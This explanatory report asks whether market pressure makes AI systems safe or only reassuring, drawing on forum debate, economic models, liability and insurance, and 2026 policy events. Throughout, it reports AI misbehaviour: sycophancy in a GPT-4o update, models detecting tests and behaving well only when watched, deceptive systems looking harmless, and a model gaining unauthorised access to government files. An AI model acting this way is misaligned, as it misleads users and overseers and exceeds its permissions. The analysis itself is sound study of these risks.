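# Whether commercial pressure makes AI systems safer or only less frightening

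## What is the claim, and what does "frightening" mean in it?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train general-purpose AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that spends that much has to find buyers and stay on good terms with regulators. Some people conclude that the market will do much to make AI safe, because systems that frighten people are hard to sell and companies will build other kinds. Others reply that companies under this pressure learn to keep people calm, and that customers' calm doesn't prove a product is safe.

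Both views appear in a short exchange from December 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, and wrote *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* to explain why so many people find that expectation strange. In the comments, the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen argued that the systems that don't scare people are mostly the commercially viable ones, meaning that a company can sell or use them at a profit given what buyers, insurers, courts and regulators will accept, so Gooen expected "a lot of pressure for non-scary systems". Another commenter, Tristan Trim, agreed that the pressure exists but thought it was toward "customers and regulators not being scared".

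If Gooen is right, the systems that replace today's AI will probably be about as tame, or tamer, because wilder designs will have lost out in the market. If Trim is right, the systems on sale will cause little alarm, but that will be poor evidence that they are safe.

The optimistic view predates this thread. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). LeCun was trusting experts' judgement, while Gooen trusts the market, but both views depend on somebody noticing the danger first.

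### The systems in question

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text how to produce text of its own, such as answers, summaries and computer code. In the first stage of training, its developer runs it through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. Much of what the model can do comes from imitating people, and Byrnes thinks this is also why such models often behave in recognisably human ways.

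In reinforcement learning, the developer lets a model act, rewards desirable results and penalises undesirable ones until the model reliably does what earns reward. The model needs no human example to copy. A well-known case is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. In the thread, Byrnes called it a "scary maximizer", meaning a system that searches for whatever wins, however odd the move would seem to a person. Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to make a superhuman Go player by gentler methods, and that the same may turn out to be true of an AI that can found and run companies. Gooen's remark about commercial pressure was a reply to this argument. Gooen thought that if something replaced language models, companies would prefer a replacement that was no scarier.

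Today's products already mix the methods. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust their language models, rewarding both checkable successes, such as correct mathematics or working code, and answers that people like. Rewarding answers that people like is human-feedback training (RLHF), and it can produce what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company began withdrawing the update three days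 after releasing it. It had been training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, it said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software that gives it memory, a web browser or control of a computer. When a chatbot goes wrong, it produces bad text that somebody still has to act on, but an agent may delete files or send money before anyone can step in.

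Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps very competently. This can happen when the developer trains it towards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, which Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. For example, OpenAI wanted a helpful model but trained it partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. Trim's complaint about the market is similar, with the company in place of the model: society wants safe systems, but the market pays companies to make customers comfortable, so they learn to do that instead.

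### Frightening and hazardous

In this report, a frightening system is one that looks dangerous to customers, regulators or the public, and a hazardous system is one that can cause serious harm. A system can be either without being the other. In ordinary speech, "scary" covers both. Gooen and Byrnes used it mainly to describe machines that are opaque, hard to steer or single-minded. Trim, in reply, used it to describe how people see the machine, and some of the disagreement comes from that change in meaning. Gooen answered by pointing to systems that a company would have to trust before deploying them, and to products whose failures would annoy customers more than scare them.

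The two properties can come apart in either direction.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Frightening** | A chatbot that, in front of alarmed testers, talks a novice through making a biological weapon | A chatbot with no tools that plays a film villain and threatens to wipe out humanity |
| **Not frightening** | The GPT-4o update of April 2025, while users were still rating it highly | A program that identifies animal species in photographs |

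Both systems in the bottom row are safe-seeming, meaning that they show no behaviour that worries the people who can see it. GPT-4o soon stopped seeming safe, as complaints came in after its release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the model's flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of good ratings in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Users can at least see flattery. A system that behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested is a harder case. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

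Gooen and Trim could both accept the table, but they differ over how often real systems fall into the two mixed cells, where fright and hazard don't match. For risks in general, public alarm is a poor guide to harm. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (1994) put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at around 0.2, which means that only about 4 per cent of the variation in one goes along with variation in the other. In his 1998 summary of that work, "hazard" is the death rate and "outrage" is everything else the public counts as part of a risk, including whether people run it by choice. On this account, experts respond mostly to hazard and the public mostly to outrage.

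That number can be applied to AI only with some care. It is a consultant's round figure for harms such as deaths, illness and damage to ecosystems. It also describes the general public, whereas a bank buying an AI system employs people to look for problems. The worst hazards that people attribute to AI also have no death rate yet to compare with people's fear of them.

Specialists' worries about AI match their estimates of severity better than that, though not perfectly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance and unsafe use, however, came eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. The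 method may explain part of the gap, since every expert answered the question about concern but only those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity.

How much any such correlation between fright and hazard improves safety depends on what companies do about frightening designs. Imagine 100 possible AI designs, 20 of them hazardous. People are frightened by 16 of the hazardous designs and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so fright and hazard are strongly correlated, at about 0.66. If companies scrap all 24 frightening designs, 76 remain, of which 4 are hazardous. The share of hazardous designs has dropped from one in five to one in nineteen. In this example, commercial pressure has made AI a good deal safer, even though no one was aiming at safety.

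Now suppose that companies keep those 24 designs and retrain them until they no longer frighten anybody. If the retraining removes the hazard every time, only 4 designs in 100 are still hazardous. If it changes only the behaviour that people can see, 20 in 100 are hazardous, as before, but none of them seems frightening. A buyer who trusted a safe-seeming system was wrong one time in nineteen before this cosmetic retraining, and is wrong one time in five after it. The original correlation between frightening behaviour and hazard was real, but it broke because companies changed the behaviour and left the hazard in place. Real companies presumably scrap some designs, make some safe and change only the visible behaviour of others, and the argument is over the proportions.

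### Three versions of the claim

"The market will favour safe AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

Gooen's own comment was that companies choosing between an alarming system design and a tamer one will mostly choose the tamer, unless the alarming one turns out to be so much more capable that its advantages outweigh its drawbacks. Evidence on this would come from what companies fund, ship and abandon, and from whether customers pay more for systems that they can inspect and steer. Anyone testing the claim would have to define "alarming" beforehand. The use of reinforcement learning is hardly enough to define it, because developers already apply it to their language models, and Bengio and colleagues note that agents working with little human oversight are increasingly common across industries. An optimist can see these products as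 tame systems with some extra training, while a pessimist can see them as the gradual arrival of the alarming design.

A more modest version is that companies will repair the faults customers notice in products already on sale. The quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update supports this, but it does little to decide between Gooen and Trim, since both would expect a company to fix something its users were complaining about. It would be more useful to compare how long it took to repair two faults of similar severity, one visible to users and one visible only to the developer's staff. It would also matter whether each repair fixed the cause of the fault or only taught the model to stop showing it.

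The boldest version of the claim is that companies will avoid catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it. LeCun's remark is an example. Gooen took a weaker position, arguing that a company that makes its services highly reliable has already solved much of the alignment problem. Trim mainly worried that companies would make their systems reliable without solving alignment, and Byrnes objected that a system clever enough to be dangerous would know to look harmless.

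Sales figures and complaint records cannot show whether this version of the claim is true, because its central case is a danger that customers never see. The absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with both views, because a hazardous system may do no damage until it becomes more capable or gets an opportunity. Researchers would need to know whether a model that training has made reassuring still behaves well when it has no reason to think anyone is watching, and how developers treat dangers that only their own testers have found. Bengio and colleagues provide some evidence on the second question. They report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not wait for customers to complain, but they did release the models, and an outsider cannot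 easily tell whether they added the safeguards because they feared regulators or lawsuits or because their own staff were worried.

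## Why might a frightening AI system be hard to sell?

Many of the properties that make an AI system alarming also make it a bad product. Gooen's example was AlphaZero, the Go program, which is close to a black box (nobody can easily find out why it chose a move) and very hard to steer. A company that wanted a system to handle refunds would dislike both properties even if nobody there had heard of AI risk, because staff could not find out why the system had refused a valid claim or simply tell it that the refund policy had changed. Gooen pointed out that a language model is easier to customise because people can write instructions for it in English.

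Another commenter objected that social media companies have profited greatly from opaque recommendation algorithms, and that language models are arguably black boxes too. Gooen answered that companies use such systems despite their opacity. That is a fair answer, but it implies that enough profit can outweigh the disadvantage of opacity.

Gooen also expects companies to build agents out of many small parts. The agent would pass each piece of work to a language model with instructions for that piece, and the developer could keep each part narrow, with little information or access. For example, the part that reads a customer's complaint would have no power to send money. Byrnes expects somebody to invent a single design that can work out anything by itself, much as human brains, which have barely changed in 100,000 years, worked out how to run companies and fly to the moon. Buyers might then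 give up the separate parts, since one general system would save them the work of building them.

### What a 1 per cent chance of failure costs

Gooen called a 1 per cent chance of severe failure "pretty terrible" for systems that companies run internally, but did not say whether the 1 per cent applied to each task or to the system as a whole, and the risk differs greatly between the two.

Suppose first that the 1 per cent chance of severe failure applies to each task, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance of at least one severe failure in *n* tasks is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten tasks, 63 per cent for a hundred and almost 100 per cent for a thousand. A company running 1,000 tasks every working day would average ten severe failures a day. If each task saves $50 in wages and each severe failure costs $1 million (both figures are invented),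 the expected loss per task is $10,000, or 200 times the saving.

This company would break even only if the failure rate fell to one in 20,000. It could test whether a system was that reliable in twelve weeks, the time it takes to do 60,000 tasks. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that many tasks in a row without a severe failure would give it 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in 20,000. Gooen's argument is very strong for failures of this kind, because the company can see that it is losing its own money, so a developer with a more reliable system has something valuable to sell.

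Now suppose 1 per cent is the chance that the system has a single hidden fault, which shows only in a rare situation, such as the first time the system controls a very large sum of money. The company would learn almost nothing from twelve weeks without a failure, because a system with the fault would have run just as well. Even a company that knew the odds might go ahead. If the fault would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss is $10 million, less than the $12.5 million it saves on wages in a year of 250 working days.

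Catastrophic misalignment would resemble the hidden fault more than the daily failures. One commenter rejected Gooen's view that reliable services solve much of the alignment problem and called reliability part of the problem, because if a group is planning a coup against you, you are better off if its members all have dementia. The commenter added that spreadsheets and bulldozers do valuable work at very low risk, and that systems incapable of plotting have no bearing on the hardest part of alignment. Gooen's mechanism may therefore produce very dependable systems without showing which of them are aligned.

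### Embarrassment and the business customer

An AI product can also fail by disgracing the company that made it. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argued in *If your AI model is going to sell* that safety work gives companies a competitive advantage, because they can't make money from a model they have had to take down.

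Belfield's evidence came from chatbots and similar models. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it made racist remarks. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it invented academic papers. ChatGPT grew to more than 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it, and Belfield thought this safety was the key to its success. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, and that the model was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content.

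These are a few chosen cases, and ChatGPT also had what Belfield called a nice interface and remarkable word of mouth. The failures were also easy to detect. Any user could see that Tay was offensive, and experts could quickly check that Galactica's papers did not exist. Even visible failures didn't always end a product. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him, Microsoft limited the number of messages in a conversation, and the chatbot stopped answering questions about itself. Such a change could calm customers without anyone learning why the model had made threats, and Belfield wrote at the time that the cause was unclear.

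Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about business customers. When asked at a Stanford business school talk whether safety and revenue were in tension, she replied that most businesses don't want unsafe models and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). A business is in some ways harder to satisfy than a private user, since it can employ people to test a model and it pays for the damage if the model deletes its files. Her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that the company had chosen to sell to businesses because this was "synergistic" with its focus on safety, as Gomez reported in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*.

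Both Amodeis have a product to sell, and it would take sales evidence to show whether customers really pay for safety. But Anthropic's handling of one model, Claude Mythos, suggests where that claim stops being true. Mythos is good at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic delayed its general release and first let a small group of vetted organisations use it for defence. Daniela Amodei admitted at Stanford that it is uncomfortable to tell customers who want a model that they must wait until others have patched their software. Dario Amodei later wrote that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. He was answering a critic of Anthropic's safety record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. But months earlier he had made a similar complaint on a podcast, saying that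 the company's safety work made commercial pressure "even harder" (Fortune, 2026).

The customers in this case wanted the model, and much of the danger was to other people, whose software had unrepaired flaws. Anthropic seems to have lost some of its lead by being cautious, and its caution may only have delayed the danger. In Observer's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026), Daniela Amodei says that defenders need a head start because, if Anthropic doesn't eventually release a model of that level to the public, another company will.

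Dario Amodei proposes to address this problem through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a commercially successful company spurs its rivals to become safer. This works only if rivals find the safer practices worth copying, and they have much more reason to copy a feature that attracts customers than a delay that drives them away.

### Competition and the courts

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that many organisations will supply AI systems, each with several rivals of similar ability. He expects these organisations to be "pushed by law and competition" to make their systems behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want.

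On misalignment, Hanson argues that a system's makers and customers roughly choose the values its actions express, see those values constantly in its ordinary behaviour, and can test it in unusual situations. They also mostly bear the harm from their own mistakes, which in his view gives them good reason to keep watching and testing. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, an introductory explainer, gives the example of a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher. The owner or the family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand next time, and over the years manufacturers learn to build robots that don't do this.

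The weak point is the claim that the harm falls mostly on makers and customers. Economists call harm to anyone other than the seller or buyer an externality. Hanson accepts that competition sometimes produces externalities, such as pollution, but considers them rare. AI has already produced some. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This harmed the Australian government, which may or may not have been a customer.

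To address harms to outsiders, Hanson proposes extending liability law and perhaps making companies carry enough insurance. Hanson has also proposed making AI owners pay for near misses, with higher damages the closer the miss. A company might owe a large sum, for example, if its system tried to hide its plans and failed. This would let courts act while there is still somebody to sue. However, it covers only failures that people notice, and the explainer with the robot makes a more basic objection, that liability works only while AI systems don't bypass or destroy the legal order.

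Hanson thinks AI systems will stay under control, because a system could escape everyone's control only after a sudden leap in ability, produced by a technology that improves abilities broadly and that one project keeps secret for a long time. Each of those conditions is rare, and Hanson thinks the combination is rarer still. Hanson also finds it unlikely that owners who constantly test a very profitable system would miss a radical change in its values. AI systems may deceive when they can get away with it, Hanson admits, but so do people, which is why employers and auditors test for deception. This comparison is less comforting if models can often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, because an employee who always knew when the auditors were coming would be much harder to catch.

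### When the public says no

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 post that even people who only wanted to win the race to build human-level AI should invest in alignment, because society would not let them deploy a system without it.

Aschenbrenner compared AI with covid. In February 2020 a few people were panicking and almost nobody else was paying attention, but a few weeks later the United States went into lockdown. He expected AI to go the same way as it grew more powerful, with the press, the public, developers' own staff and the national security establishment all putting pressure on developers. In his view, no board would approve a release while newspapers were reporting that many serious experts thought it might go badly wrong. He asked whether anyone really expected to be allowed to deploy a system that had, or was widely believed to have,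 a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity.

Developers would therefore have to show that their systems were safe, and Aschenbrenner thought they were not on track to do so. Their methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people can't reliably judge 100,000 lines of code they don't understand. Alignment could thus become the "binding constraint" on deployment, the limit that holds a company back even if it eases all the others. Even a chance of this could make alignment work valuable. If a deployment would earn $100 billion but has a 50% chance of being blocked for lack of a convincing alignment method, such a method is worth up to $50 billion in expectation. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that companies might therefore keep these methods secret from one another.

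A commenter named Akash replied that he had felt the same unease about Belfield's article. He argued that companies will pay to make a system appear to do what users want, which differs from making one that does what they want and continues to do so as it becomes more powerful. Commercial incentives would prevent more episodes like Bing's but would not lead companies to fund work on the hardest problems. These include deception, in which a model behaves well because it detects that people are watching, and finding ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check. Customers won't pay for solutions to these problems because they cannot see whether a developer has solved them.

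Akash also worried that companies would spend heavily on human-feedback training and similar methods, which remove bad behaviour from today's models but may fail on stronger ones. If everyone concentrated on the problems that block sales, Akash wrote, people would probably fool themselves into thinking that systems were safe when they only appeared so.

Some safety work does have buyers. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of the safety company Apollo Research, argues only that certain tools both reduce the risk from AI and earn a profit. The argument covers systems that could run research projects that would take an expert six months or longer, and the post concedes that the case is less clear for superintelligence. It therefore does not rebut Akash's point about the systems that worried him most.

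Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner on different grounds, pointing out that he had never relied mainly on customers. He expected the constraint to come from governments, public campaigns and perhaps industry standards, and it could include tests for misalignment that are much harder to fool than customers are. On this reading, customers don't need to notice a hidden hazard, as long as somebody with the power to stop a release insists on looking for it. A further commenter listed what that would require: prominent experts who understand the risks and demand rigorous answers, policymakers who listen to them, and laws or other powers that let policymakers act. This commenter doubted that regulating deployment would be enough, and expected that governments would eventually have to regulate development too, which is much harder.

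Much of this forecast came true in 2026. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its model GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, with the government approving each customer. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. By July officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Business Standard reports that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

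Aschenbrenner was right that the national security establishment would get involved, but it has mostly worried about misuse. The request to OpenAI came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office, and the reported concern was what the model could do in the wrong hands. A model that did exactly what its user intended could raise the same concern. A developer can address it by choosing its customers carefully, without making any progress on alignment.

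The government may also be checking for misalignment, but outsiders cannot tell. In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the standards were confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say who had taken part.

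Experts inside AI companies have raised the alarm. In July more than 1,000 employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Davis recounts in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, agreed that it could, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Trump dismissed such warnings and called the idea of worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

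Hubinger's figure is close to the one in Aschenbrenner's question, and it did not stop anybody from releasing models. Dario Amodei published an essay in September urging a slowdown, and The Straits Times notes that Anthropic released a new version of one of its most powerful models days later. The comparison isn't exact, since Hubinger estimated the risk from AI in general over a decade, while Aschenbrenner asked about a single system. Aschenbrenner could also say that the real test will come with superhuman systems, when public fear may be much greater. For now, a company can still sell its current models to anyone the government permits, even after a senior employee says publicly that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

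## When does a profit-seeking company pay for real safety?

A company that cares only about profit will keep paying for safety as long as another dollar of safety work saves it more than a dollar. How much safety this buys depends mainly on how much of the damage from accidents the company has to pay for, and on whether its customers can tell a safe system from one that only seems safe.

### A market in which safety pays

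In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety training companies would buy in such a market. An AI developer, which Tsoy calls the provider, sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine.

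The provider first decides how much safety training to give the chatbot. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the access fee and may add safety training of its own, perhaps using its private data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. In the basic version of the economic model, the provider pays nothing for accidents, so it gains from safety training only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer chatbot.

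More training always reduces accidents, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. If *x* is the total level of safety, counting the model's baseline, the provider's training and the agency's own, accidents cost the agency *b*/*x*^β for each unit it sells. An agency that does any training of its own will bring the total up to

*x* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and will pay for whatever the provider has not already supplied. The symbols mean the following:

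- *b* is the accident cost per unit sold when the chatbot has only its baseline level of safety, which Tsoy sets at 1.
- β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases.
- *A* is how much profit the agency loses when its cost per unit rises by one. It is larger for an agency that sells more.
- λ is the price of one unit of safety training.

If β = 1, doubling the safety level halves the accidents. If the provider also adds no training, the formula becomes the square root of *bA*/λ. When *bA*/λ is 400, the agency brings safety up to 20, buying 19 units itself. If the agency bears only a quarter of the accident cost, because its customers and other people bear the rest, *bA*/λ falls to 100 and the agency stops at a safety level of 10. The risk of an accident doubles, even though the agency has calculated just as carefully as before.

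Competition helps in one respect, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Taking customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. By Tsoy's formulas, ten agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical would each reach twice that level when β = 1. This supports Hanson's view that competition pushes companies to look after their customers, but only up to a point. Extra competitors also shrink each agency's sales, and an agency that sells less has less reason to invest in safety.

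The provider is more likely to spend too little on safety. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer at once, but it gets only the share of the benefit it can bargain for, never all of it. The agencies might all gain by paying the provider to do more, but none offers to because each negotiates its own fee alone.

In this model, a minimum safety standard never lowers safety, whether the regulator applies it to the provider or to the agencies, but a very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to give up the chatbot. Higher fines increase safety investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents that are fined. If a regulator only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, safety stays the same because the provider charges the agencies higher fees to cover the cost.

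Tsoy states that the model covers faults such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which developers can steadily reduce with more training data, and that it excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to make companies comply. Because the regulator in the model can always measure safety, we can learn little from it about companies that improve only the appearance of safety.

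### A weak rule that backfires

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) are less optimistic about minimum standards. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

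Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that floor, but the developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the whole 0.49 and will still earn a tiny profit. Safety drops to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. By the same formulas, a floor of 0.38 would lower safety to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model there is always some weak floor on the specialist that backfires, provided both companies receive part of the revenue.

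A rule that binds both companies can do much better. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to raise it to 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company already wanted the other to do more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise reliable.

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to the simpler assumptions that Laufer and colleagues make about costs, competition and bargaining. Neither paper tests its model on data from real companies, so it is hard to say how large the danger is. Still, it seems risky to regulate only the businesses that use AI and expect developers to keep making safer models on their own. Both papers also assume that safety is a number everyone can see, an assumption that Trim's objection calls into question.

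### When buyers cannot judge safety

A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are an example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Protection against a rare AI disaster is similar, because a year without a disaster is very weak evidence that the protection works.

Suppose a safe system costs $120 per user to supply and is worth $200 to the buyer, while a system that only seems safe costs $80 and is worth $100. Buyers cannot tell them apart and think half the systems on sale are safe, so they will pay up to $150 for either. At that price, a developer earns $30 per user on the safe system and $70 on the other. As developers switch to the more profitable system, buyers become suspicious and the price falls towards $100. Once it drops below $120, developers can no longer sell the safe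 system without losing money, even though buyers would pay up to $200 for it if they could recognise it.

Real people do somewhat better than this, at least when they can learn from results. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how far to rely on AI systems of unknown quality. Their decisions improved over time, but they still relied on AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad systems were rare. Partial disclosure of the systems' quality helped markedly by steering people away from the bad ones. This supports even imperfect disclosure rules. However, the participants were judging how well the systems performed, and buyers can't learn about a hidden hazard that way.

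Distrust can also stop people from buying at all. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language models played both experts selling treatments and their customers. In one market, customers could check which treatment they had received, which in theory should keep experts honest. But most experts chose prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable whatever the customer needed, and no customer approached an expert. Markets in experiments with people have often failed in a similar way. An honest developer facing such customers has a strong reason to look for proof they would believe, so distrust may produce some demand for real safety.

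Developers already have much of the information that buyers would want, such as what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays private, partly for legitimate commercial reasons.

### When the loss falls on somebody else

The travel agency shows how an externality affects a company's choices. The agency pays a quarter of its accident costs, and we assume for simplicity that outsiders bear the rest. When it lowers its safety level from 20 to 10, it saves 10 units of money on training and its share of accident costs rises from 5 to 10, so it gains 5. The outsiders' share rises from 15 to 30, so they lose three times what the agency gains, and they had no say in the decision.

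Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure and give the example of AI used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The victim may never have been a customer of the company that built the system. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but a victim may struggle to connect the harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders and users can all blame one another.

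Liability that depends on proof can also reward a company for only appearing safe. If a company pays only for harms that victims can trace to it, it saves as much by making the connection hard to prove as by preventing the harm, and a company that cared only about profit would choose whichever was cheaper.

Even a court that traced every harm could not collect more than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million a year. A precaution that costs $800 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by only $250 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it.

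Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay a court's judgment against it in full. The problem is worst for the largest disasters. The developer would pay in full for a faulty refund or a deleted database, but any damage beyond $50 billion would cost it nothing more. It therefore spends first on preventing small failures, which customers are also likely to notice.

Companies also have a weak incentive to pay for safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that it has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit spills over to other companies. A developer's competitors may use its discoveries for free. Trout adds that a race for market share and the overconfidence common in young industries make AI companies even less likely to spend enough.

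### When effort follows the score

A company may unintentionally shift its effort from making its products safe to making them look safe. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

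Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Five fix faults that show up in public tests, and each prevents $1 million of harm a year. The other five look for hidden hazards, and each prevents $3 million. Together they prevent $20 million of harm a year. The company then introduces a bonus for better test scores. The researchers work harder and do the work of twelve people, but ten people's worth now goes into the tests and only two people's worth into hidden hazards. They now prevent $16 million of harm a year, a fifth less than before.

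Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests weakening bonuses for measured work, or giving measured and unmeasured work to different people, so that nobody loses money by doing the unmeasured work. A developer can organise its own staff this way, but it is much harder to stop customers from choosing the model with the best published scores.

There is some evidence that AI test scores miss important faults. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. In a separate study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

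How much this matters depends on whether work on visible faults also reduces hidden ones. If a model deletes files and hides its mistakes for the same reason, fixing that cause will improve both its score and its safety, and the bonus does good. Gooen's claim that very reliable services solve much of the alignment problem depends on such shared causes being common. If they are rare, the market leaves fewer researchers looking for hidden faults by attracting them to visible ones.

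### Could insurers do the checking?

An insurer has its own money at stake and can hire experts to judge what a company's customers cannot. It can inspect the company, charge it less if it is careful, make it bear the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. Insurers have also written safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied governments for stricter rules.

Insurance can give even a judgment-proof company a financial reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. Suppose a law required the $50 billion developer to carry $200 billion of cover. If the insurer charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $2 billion a year, or $1 billion if the developer took the $800 million precaution. The precaution would now pay for itself, even though the cover is only a fifth of the possible damage.

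Insurance encourages real safety only if the insurer can tell whether a precaution reduces the risk. Insurance can also lead clients to take less care because somebody else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, and the record is mixed. Some insurers have charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

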